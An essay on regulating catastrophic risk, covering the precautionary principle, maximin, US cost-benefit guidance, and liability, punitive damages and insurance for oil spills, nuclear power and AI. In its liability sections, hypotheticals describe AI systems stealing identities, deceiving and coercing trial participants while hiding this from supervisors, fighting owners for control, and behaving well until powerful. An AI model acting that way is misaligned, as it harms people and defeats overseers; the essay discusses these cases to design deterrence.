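When probabilities are unknown, many governments turn to the precautionary principle. Its weak form, which few people dispute, is that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it. Its strong form requires regulators to act against any possible serious harm, usually by forbidding an activity until its promoters have shown that it is safe. Posner's modest version only tilts cost-benefit analysis towards caution. According to Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012), the European Union favours the principle, while American regulators mostly prefer numerical risk assessment.

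Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it forbids both action and inaction. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with research on new pathogens, which might cause a pandemic or might provide the tools to stop one. A regulator who must prevent every possible catastrophe can neither allow the research nor ban it. Sunstein argues that when the principle seems to provide clear guidance, it is often because people are thinking about how bad an outcome would be and neglecting how likely it is. Supporters reply that people handle probabilities badly anyway, and that the principle corrects for this. However, it corrects only for worrying too little, and people also worry too much about some hazards.

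Sunstein did not give up on precaution. He proposed narrower principles for two kinds of harm, the irreversible and the catastrophic.

### Paying to keep an option open

Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* argues that when a harm is irreversible and officials know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor may pay a small sum now for the right to decide on a purchase later, with better information.

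Suppose a company wants to release an engineered organism that spreads by itself and kills crop pests. The benefits are worth $10 billion in the first decade and $40 billion after that. There is also a chance p that the organism will destroy useful species, causing $400 billion of damage, and nobody could recall it. The government can allow the release now, or spend $1 billion on a ten-year trial in containment that would reveal the danger. Leaving out discounting, the expected net benefits in billions of dollars are

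release now: 50 − 400p

trial first: 40(1 − p) − 1 = 39 − 40p.

If p is 10%, releasing the organism now is worth $10 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but running the trial first is worth $35 billion. The two choices are equally good when p is 11/360, or about 3%, so the government doesn't need an exact probability. It should run the trial if it thinks p is higher than that.

The trial is worth so much because the release is irreversible. Suppose the company could recall the organism after ten years if it proved harmful, with only $20 billion of damage done. Releasing the organism now would then be worth 50 − 60p, and the government should insist on a trial only if p were above 55%.

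The option is also less valuable if the trial is unreliable. If it missed half of the dangerous organisms, running it first would be worth 39 − 220p, and the break-even probability would rise from 3% to about 6%. Waiting can itself do harm. Sunstein points out that delay in a pandemic may lead to many deaths, and that officials who know too little to judge the danger usually can't calculate the harm from delay either.

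### Choosing the least bad worst case

Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that officials should take special precautions against the worst case when the risk is catastrophic. His abstract gives three reasons: people sometimes underrate huge expected losses, politicians put off precautions whose benefits come late, and the probabilities may be unknown.

Neglect is a reason to do cost-benefit analysis properly, but unknown probabilities call for a different decision rule. The usual candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the probabilities would choose B, which is also the maximin choice.

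Gardiner defends the rule only under three conditions, which he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

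The next table compares maximin with expected value. Each row has a cautious option and a bold one, and the same event determines whether both turn out well or badly. The payoffs in the first two rows come from Sunstein. The third row increases the possible loss in the second to $10 trillion. The last row is Gardiner's example, assuming that a bullet is fatal, a life is worth $7 million (Posner's figure) and a slap costs nothing.

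| Cautious option, good/bad outcome | Bold option, good/bad outcome | Bold option has the higher expected value if the chance of the bad outcome is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / −5 | 15 / −6 | 83% |
| Ban a technology: 0 / 0 | Allow it: +$2 billion / −$10 million | 99.5% |
| Ban a technology: 0 / 0 | Allow it: +$2 billion / −$10 trillion | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| $50 / a slap | $100 / a fatal bullet | 1 in 140,000 |

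Under maximin, officials choose the cautious option in every row. In the second row this is a poor choice unless the technology is almost certain to fail, and Sunstein would reject the rule there if the country can easily bear a loss of $10 million. In the third row, maximin and expected value lead to the same choice unless officials can be confident that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 5,000. Officials can therefore do a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, as Sunstein recommends, if they know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

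Farber proposes a compromise that he calls the α-precautionary principle. Officials judge each option by a weighted average of its best and worst plausible cases, where α, the weight on the worst case, runs from 0 to 1 and expresses their pessimism. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, an official with an α of 0.7 treats the harm as

0.3 × $1 billion + 0.7 × $10 billion = $7.3 billion.

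With α at 1, the rule becomes maximin. Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand the choice of α, which experts would otherwise bury in technical assumptions. But the arithmetic uses α as if it were a probability. To allow the technology in the third row of the table, an official would have to set α below 0.02%, and few people could say whether they are that optimistic. When the worst case is extinction, almost any α an official is likely to choose will lead to the most cautious option.

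### What maximin can cost

In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating it. The third is fat tails, the subject of Weitzman's dismal theorem, and the fourth is Knightian uncertainty.

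Even in those situations, precautions may be very expensive. People should pay a dollar to eliminate an uncertain catastrophe, but regulators rarely face such easy choices. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the lesser hazards.

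A precaution can also prevent what Sunstein calls "miracles", the extraordinarily good outcomes that a new technology might bring. Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug, even though the expected number harmed is only 50 if the danger would affect 5 million people. Sunstein could answer that maximin is the wrong rule here because the drug's probability of failure is known. When probabilities are unknown, he advises considering best cases as well as worst cases. If two options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case, he would choose that one.

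A precaution may itself carry an uncertain risk of disaster. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, might prevent extreme warming but might also disrupt the rains that billions of people depend on. Officials then have to compare two worst cases without knowing the probability of either.

Phillips-Robins makes the more basic objection that maximin often gives no advice. No policy can rule out a terrible pandemic, so the worst outcome is the same whatever the government does, and officials cannot use the rule to tell a good policy from a useless one. Farber's approach avoids this problem when officials apply it to models, because a vaccine programme, for example, can lower the expected number of deaths in the most pessimistic model.

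Economists have also long objected that maximin is reasonable only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake. Someone who would make any sacrifice to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is absurdly cautious, but people under Knightian uncertainty don't know whether the chance is one in a million or one in two.

### Sunstein's advice on AI

Sunstein's 2024 paper repeatedly uses AI as an example. He asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Rawls's first condition, that the probabilities are unknown, therefore seems to hold. The third, that the worst outcome is unacceptable, also seems to hold if the worst case is extinction. The second, that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, does not hold, because eliminating the worst case would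 also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

He concludes that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases. He thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He is willing to accept that governments may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

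This leaves open how strong the measures should be. Sunstein's argument about lost gains counts against a permanent ban, but it applies less strongly to a short delay for testing, which works like the trial in the engineered-organism example. The political theorist Jon Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner thought in 2006 that genetically modified crops were a good case for it. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and he presents them as a warning about applying the rule.

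### Can officials avoid probabilities?

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that one can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply these probabilities. New Yorkers who take the subway to work show that they consider the chance of a terrorist attack on it that day very small, even if they say that nobody can put a number on it.

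Decision theorists support this view with a Dutch book argument. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a pandemic strikes within ten years, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone willing to pay 60 cents for each will spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1. Someone willing to sell both for a total of less than $1 will also lose money whatever happens. To avoid such guaranteed losses, people must price their bets according to the rules of probability, which here means that the two prices add up to exactly $1.

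Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker cannot refuse to bet, because doing nothing about a danger is also a bet, and society bears the loss if it goes wrong. He therefore considers deep uncertainty, his term for uncertainty that nobody can quantify, an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. He accepts that people reason badly about probabilities, but thinks the remedy is to make better estimates, since intuitive rules such as maximin suffer from the same biases. Even Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic calls for some judgement of how likely it is, and Phillips-Robins would rather officials used that judgement in a cost-benefit analysis.

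The economists John Kay and Mervyn King take the opposite view in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). In a passage that Phillips-Robins quotes, they write that describing pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots in terms of probabilities is "to mislead ourselves and others". They think people can discuss such events only by telling stories about them. Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could be pressed into giving the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the answer. Sunstein adds that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not prove that the dogs know those probabilities.

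Friedman's argument establishes less than he claimed, because most choices imply only a range of probabilities. A government that orders a trial of the engineered organism acts as if the chance of disaster were above 3%, but would make the same choice at 4% or 40%. Kay and King are right that an exact figure would be false precision, but their stories cannot replace probabilities. A story about how the organism might destroy useful species shows only that the danger is possible. The government still has to judge whether its chance is nearer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

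Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities. Break-even analysis is therefore the better place to start for most catastrophic risks. Maximin matters mainly when the plausible range is so wide that action would be justified at some probabilities within it but not at others.

### Cut-offs and Circular A-4

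American agencies sometimes ignore uncertain risks, in addition to rounding small ones down to zero. According to Farber, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court similarly allowed the commission to assume, when licensing reactors, that permanently buried waste would release no radioactivity, although the commission acknowledged that this was uncertain.

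A fixed cut-off produces strange results when many lives are at stake. Suppose an agency ignores any risk below 1 in a million per year. It would count removing an extinction risk just above that line as saving about 8,000 lives a year on average, but would give no value to removing one just below it. The agency would also ignore twenty separate hazards of 1 in 1.5 million each, although their combined risk is about 1 in 75,000.

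Phillips-Robins suggests a less arbitrary safeguard against far-fetched disaster scenarios, becoming more sceptical as the claimed benefits grow. A claim that a rule will save billions of lives more often rests on a faulty analysis than a claim that it will save ten. In some statistical models, this scepticism grows so fast that a larger claimed benefit lowers the expected value of the policy.

Since 1993, federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, an agency that lacked data could consider deferring its decision to gather more, but it also had to consider the cost of delay. The 2003 version had no section on catastrophic risk, which Phillips-Robins proposed adding. In the same version, OMB told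 agencies to discount future costs and benefits at 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $1,200 today.

OMB replaced the circular in November 2023 and lowered the main discount rate to 2%, at which the same damage counts as about $138,000. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to LUMSA's *U.S. Final Circular A-4* (2023). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the new version, as the Economic Policy Institute records in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, and at the end of January 2025 Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to bring back the 2003 text. In April, OMB's director restored the 1992 version of the companion circular on federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

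The argument over the guidance continued in 2026. In February, Cordes, one of the 2023 draft's eight peer reviewers, argued with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that new scholarship justified a revision. In November, the White House still required cost-benefit analysis, and two policy analysts argued that it gave little useful guidance on many tax and benefit rules (Speck 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

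Some agencies have changed how they use cost-benefit analysis. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a monetary value on some health benefits of cleaner air, because the figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the agency would still estimate the reductions in emissions and that the Clean Air Act had not changed. If uncertainty justifies leaving out monetary values for air pollution, which scientists have studied for decades, it would also justify leaving them out for almost any catastrophic risk. The Department of Transportation leaves more to officials' judgement. Under a rule it issued in April, they may skip the cost-benefit analysis if they can explain why the safety need makes one unnecessary, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule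 to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking* (2026).

Circular A-4 covers only regulations, whichever version is in force. Decisions about which pathogen research to fund, or how to keep nuclear weapons safe, mostly fall outside it. Phillips-Robins therefore proposed that the president order each agency whose work involves catastrophic risks to submit a yearly plan. The plan would include experts' estimates of how likely and how severe the dangers are, an account of the uncertainty, and proposals for reducing the dangers.

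## Liability and taxes on risk

After a government decides how much precaution a hazard warrants, it still has to get companies to take that precaution. Private firms run most of the oil wells, reactors and AI systems that could cause a disaster, and much of the harm would fall on people outside those firms. Liability law makes firms pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it without the government having to tell them how.

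Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million of expected loss, which is more than it costs, so it is worth buying. A firm that would have to pay the full $100 billion saves the same $100 million in expected damages, so it takes the precaution out of self-interest.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care. A judge may define reasonable care using the Hand rule, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected losses it would prevent. Under strict liability, the firm pays even if it was careful. In theory, both rules lead firms to take the right precautions. A firm facing strict liability takes every precaution that costs less than the expected damages it avoids, and a firm facing a negligence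 rule takes the same ones to escape liability altogether.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, prefer strict liability for deepwater drilling. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the damage, whereas to find negligence it must work out how much care was reasonable in an operation that the firm understands far better than outsiders do.

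Strict liability also covers choices that courts rarely examine in negligence cases. The American law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian in a large SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. A negligence rule also gives developers little reason to look for new safety methods.

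Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) to fill gaps until regulators act, but they worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer captures all the benefits. But if an AI system would bring the public $5 billion of benefits, do $2 billion of expected harm and earn its developer $1 billion, strict liability would stop a project worth having. Weil would reward such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. This could work, but the government would then have to estimate benefits that may be as uncertain as the harms.

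### The judgment-proof problem

The example of the $50 million precaution assumed that the firm could pay $100 billion. If everything it owns is worth $10 billion, the most it can lose is $10 billion, and a 0.1-point cut in the probability reduces its expected loss by only $10 million. It will refuse the precaution, even though society's expected loss would fall by $100 million. The firm would need assets of $50 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

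Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Liability gives it too little incentive to reduce the size of an accident as well as its probability. A measure that cut the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion would save the firm nothing, since either loss would bankrupt it. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once damages are large enough to ruin an AI developer, further harm does not affect its finances.

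A negligence rule can work better here. If taking the precaution frees the firm from all liability, the firm compares the $50 million cost with its whole expected liability, not just the savings from the 0.1-point reduction. It will take the precaution whenever the chance of an accident without it is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million. But this works only if the court knows which precaution to require, which is hard to determine for new technologies.

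Insurance raises the amount a firm can pay, but only up to a point. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil puts the largest current liability policies at around $10 billion. At $10 million per death, that covers about 1,000 deaths.

Liability has other weaknesses that more money would not cure:

- Courts generally award damages only for foreseeable harm, and *Addressing catastrophic risks* points out that a catastrophe may be too rare for anyone to have anticipated it. Before the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner had projected a tsunami of at most 18.7 feet. The wave that struck was 47 feet high.
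- Causes can be impossible to separate. If each of three firms could have prevented an accident alone, or if none could have, there is no logical way to divide the blame among them.
- Money cannot repair some losses. Courts compensate families for lost earnings, but American awards usually leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Firms therefore pay less for a death than people would pay to prevent it.
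- After human extinction there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. The well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil, and the economic losses totaled tens of billions of dollars.

American law already imposed strict liability for oil spills, but it capped an offshore operator's damages at $75 million unless the operator had been grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broken federal safety rules. Operators had to show that they could pay a set amount, which was usually $35 million or less and never more than $150 million. A public fund could contribute as much as $1 billion per spill.

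BP paid far more than the cap. Under heavy pressure from President Obama, it waived the cap while denying gross negligence, and set up a $20 billion fund. By May 2011 it had paid out almost $6 billion. BP could afford this because it was the world's fourth-largest oil company, with revenues of $297 billion in 2010. The next operator to cause a spill might be much poorer, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser think a medium-sized operator would have left many of BP's victims unpaid.

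### A two-tier system

Abolishing the liability cap alone could make matters worse. Small firms with little to lose would still drill, because bankruptcy would limit what they paid. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore propose combining unlimited damages with a tax and a requirement that firms prove they have the resources to pay.

In the first tier, the company that holds the lease and operates the well is strictly liable for all direct losses. It alone is liable to the victims, but it can recover money from its contractors if their contracts allow. After the 2010 spill, investigators found eight principal causes involving BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and a court would have struggled to divide the blame. Making one company liable removes the need to do so and gives that company a reason to supervise its contractors.

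Before drilling, the company must show that its assets, insurance and claims on contractors could cover a very large spill. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest a threshold of $20 billion for deepwater wells in the Gulf, the size of BP's fund. For other activities, they suggest the worst loss so far, or a sum that losses have only a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding in the next decade. A higher threshold keeps out some efficient firms and reduces competition, but it also excludes firms that have little reason to be careful.

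The second tier is a tax equal to the expected losses above that threshold. Suppose a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing losses above $20 billion, and that such losses average $50 billion. The annual tax is

(1/1,000) × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $30 million.

The figures are only illustrative. A thousand such wells would have one such disaster a year on average, far more than actually occur.

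The tax can also correct the incentives of the firm with $10 billion. Damages cover the first $10 billion of its possible $100 billion accident, and the tax covers the other $90 billion. The $50 million precaution now saves the firm $10 million in expected damages and $90 million in tax, so the firm buys it.

This works only if the tax falls when the firm takes more care. With a flat fee per well, the precaution would again save just $10 million. The government must therefore know how each firm's precautions change the odds of a disaster, yet Viscusi and Zeckhauser distrust regulators partly because firms know much more than regulators do. They acknowledge that setting the tax takes more information than setting damages, which is why they rely mainly on the first tier. They also note that similar public schemes, such as the American pension guarantee, tend to charge far too little because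 officials underestimate fat tails.

### Pricing the tax by auction

*Addressing catastrophic risks* proposes letting private firms set the price. Oil companies and insurers would bid to cover a small share, say 5%, of any loss above the operator's proven resources. If the lowest bid is $2 million, covering the whole excess should cost twenty times as much, or $40 million. The operator pays the bidder $2 million for covering its 5% and pays the government the remaining $38 million as tax.

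The bidders can disagree widely about the odds, even though they have money at stake and may know more than officials. The next table shows what three bidders would charge, without any profit, to cover 5% of a $30 billion excess loss.

| Bidder's estimate of the annual chance | Price for 5% | Implied price of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $150,000 | $3 million |
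| 1 in 100,000 | $15,000 | $300,000 |

The lowest bid wins, so the most optimistic bidder sets the tax. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the operator pays a hundredth of what it should, and the bidder may collect premiums for decades before discovering the mistake. Using the median bid would reduce this bias. Bidders nervous about unknown odds might instead add a large margin, which would push the tax too high.

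Bidders' estimates would probably be closer together for oil wells. Companies had drilled 3,754 deepwater wells in the Gulf by 2011, and crews lost control of a well in 79 other reported accidents in American waters between 1996 and 2009. Bidders could use these smaller accidents to estimate how often a large one will follow, but they have no comparable record for advanced AI.

A bidder can also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all it would owe. If the excess loss is $1 trillion, a bidder with a 5% share owes $50 billion. If it has $10 billion, it can lose only a fifth of what it owes, so it can profitably charge a fifth of the proper price. The auction fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A selfish bidder could sell its promise to pay for next to nothing, however likely extinction was.

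### Making AI developers strictly liable

No court could award damages after human extinction, so Weil wants courts to charge for the risk beforehand. He proposes strict liability for certain harms from AI and extra damages when a smaller accident reveals a larger danger.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that American law mostly requires someone injured by an AI system to prove that its developer failed to take reasonable care. The victim has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count as one. Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. They could extend it to AI systems that developers can't predict or control, or legislatures could require courts to do so.

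Weil helped design one such measure, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he defended in 2025. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user may be blameless, and the victims may be unable to identify anything the developer should have done differently. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong and if neither the user nor any firm that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some civil wrongs depend on a person's state of mind. Where a court would infer that state of mind from a human's behaviour, the bill would require the court to presume the same of the AI system unless the defendant shows otherwise.

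The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objected that differing state laws would burden small developers and that state judges lacked the necessary expertise. He supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI rules, which the House of Representatives had included in a budget bill. Weil replied that strict liability sets no specific requirements, so firms face much the same incentive in every state. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July 2025.

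A bill of this kind makes it easier for victims to win in court, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem, which the second part of Weil's proposal is meant to solve.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, and one economic reason for them is that some wrongdoers escape. If a firm that dumps toxic waste at night has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught, making it pay four times the harm restores the right incentive. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would abolish punitive damages for oil spills because a large spill is always noticed. Weil applies the same logic to AI but supports punitive damages there, because a developer that causes a large enough catastrophe will always escape paying for it.

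In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, the system deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. Weil considers paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund so that plaintiffs don't keep all of the money.

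Not every accident says much about catastrophic risk, so Weil's formula gives more to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected with it. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, he sets one plaintiff's punitive damages at

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm too large for any court to collect damages for, here $2 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm for which the developer could pay. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1, and if they cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of E<sub>P</sub> over all the injuries.

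Suppose the same system also makes billing errors that cost another hundred people $100,000 each. Let E<sub>P</sub> be 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the billing victims, which makes the average 0.6. Each participant receives

$2 billion × (1/200) × (1/0.6) = $16.7 million,

and each billing victim receives $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer has more reason to prevent deception than to tidy up its invoices.

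The result depends on what C<sub>T</sub> means. Suppose that before release there was a 10% chance of any accident that could lead to a lawsuit. If the developer pays $2 billion when one happens, its expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Defining C<sub>T</sub> as expected harm, as the formula does, corrects this by raising the total award to $20 billion. But Weil then suggests that juries could instead use the harm the system has actually done, which brings the award back to $2 billion. Using expected harm gives the right incentive, but $20 billion is twice what the largest insurance policies cover.

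At $10 million a life, the extinction of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so a 1 in a million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. Damages of that size would bankrupt a developer with $50 billion, as would damages for a 1 in 1,000 chance, so damages alone would give it no reason to reduce the risk from the higher level to the lower. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. If a system were too risky to insure, its developer could release it only after raising enough capital to cover the risk.

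Under another proposal, shared residual liability, the other frontier AI developers would pay whatever the responsible one cannot. This would increase the money available and give competitors a reason to watch one another. When a commenter on Weil's summary proposed spreading liability among several parties, however, Weil replied that this would raise the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten, which would still not be enough to cover extinction.

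### Courts, juries and precedent

Weil accepts that American law does not yet allow the awards he wants. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. State courts could change this, but he thinks legislatures are more likely to. Legislatures can also announce the new rule before the first accident, which matters because developers respond to the damages they expect.

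A statute might not be enough to allow punitive awards this large, because the US Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil argues that such awards fit the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not, but the Supreme Court would have to accept that argument.

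Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Weil suggests using tests of AI models to do this. For each way a system might cause a disaster, testers would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and another to estimate the chance that a capable system would do it. Adding up the expected harm from all of these gives a lower bound on N, since the testers may have missed some ways. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release.

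His main defence is that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, if only implicitly. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to decide earlier and with less evidence. Juries also needn't be accurate in each case, provided their errors are not biased in one direction. Viscusi and Zeckhauser trust juries less. They cite evidence of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was, and fear that jurors punish firms for the size of the harm even when their precautions were sensible. If they are right, jurors' errors would not average out.

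The economist Robin Hanson proposes a variant that doesn't need the estimate. A court would multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each of eight danger signs that contributed to the harm, such as the system deceiving people, improving itself or fighting its owner for control. With a factor of 3, four signs would multiply the damages by 81. Juries could apply this rule more easily, but a legislature would have to choose the factor, and the award would depend more on the harm done than on the catastrophe risked.

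### When there are no warning incidents

Weil's scheme depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If developers expect few small accidents, they expect to pay little, however dangerous their systems are. Readers of his summary also worried that firms would learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

Weil concedes the risk and relies on E<sub>P</sub>, the measure of how closely an injury is connected with the catastrophic danger. A firm that reduces the number of small accidents still owes the full N when one occurs, so it gains little unless it also reduces the larger risk. But he admits that a firm pays no punitive damages if it eliminates every accident that could lead to a lawsuit, even if the chance of catastrophe hasn't changed. The systems most likely to avoid such accidents include those that behave well until they are powerful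 enough not to need to, which are among the ones he most wants to deter.

Liability might also lead firms to hide accidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw lessons for AI from cybersecurity, describe how the threat of lawsuits has led companies to put lawyers in charge of investigating data breaches and to avoid written reports that plaintiffs could use. If AI developers did the same, liability would make it harder for others to learn from their accidents.

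Liability would not cover some dangers even if every accident came to light. A developer may be unable to keep a hostile government from stealing its model. Foreign courts may not enforce an American judgment, and lawsuits would be much less effective if a government took over AI development. Weil also describes a chain of events in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system too early that does great harm. Meta's decision would have contributed to the disaster, but no court would hold it liable, so Weil thinks the publication of powerful models may need direct regulation.

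## Insurance, industry pools and government backstops

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A law that makes the company buy insurance raises that amount, and if the insurer charges less for safer conduct, the company also has a reason to take care before anything goes wrong. But catastrophes are among the hardest losses to insure.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

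Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 factories, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a fire that costs $1 million. It expects 100 fires and $100 million of claims. The number of fires varies little from year to year, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10,

so $130 million is enough to pay the claims in more than 99.5% of years. Premiums supply $100 million of this, and the insurer needs about $30 million of its own capital.

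Another insurer covers a single plant with a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is again $100 million. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, but it must keep about $9.9 billion ready for the year when the accident happens. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their capital at risk, the fire insurer has to add about $1.5 million to its premiums, and the plant's insurer nearly $500 million. The plant's owner would pay more than five times the expected loss.

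Insurers can pass on part of a large risk through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if the disaster happens. Both work best when the reinsurer or investor can combine the risk with many unrelated ones. If 10,000 factories ran the same control software, and one bug could set fire to all of them on the same day, an insurer covering them all could face a $10 billion loss at once.

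The insurance market can also cover only a limited amount of loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that the largest property and liability policies provide a few billion dollars of cover, and that companies holding several have at most about $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the company did not fund the article.

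Even $20 billion of required insurance may be too little to correct a company's incentives. The firm described earlier, with $10 billion of assets, would buy a $50 million precaution only if it had to pay for at least $50 billion of a possible $100 billion accident. If the law made it buy $20 billion of insurance, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss, it would be paying for only $30 billion and would still not buy the precaution.

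### Who would pay for an American nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. It requires reactor owners to have cover, makes them share the cost of one another's accidents and caps what they owe. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the amounts for each layer in July 2025, in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

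- Each site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurance companies, which charges about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
- If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer holds about $15 billion.
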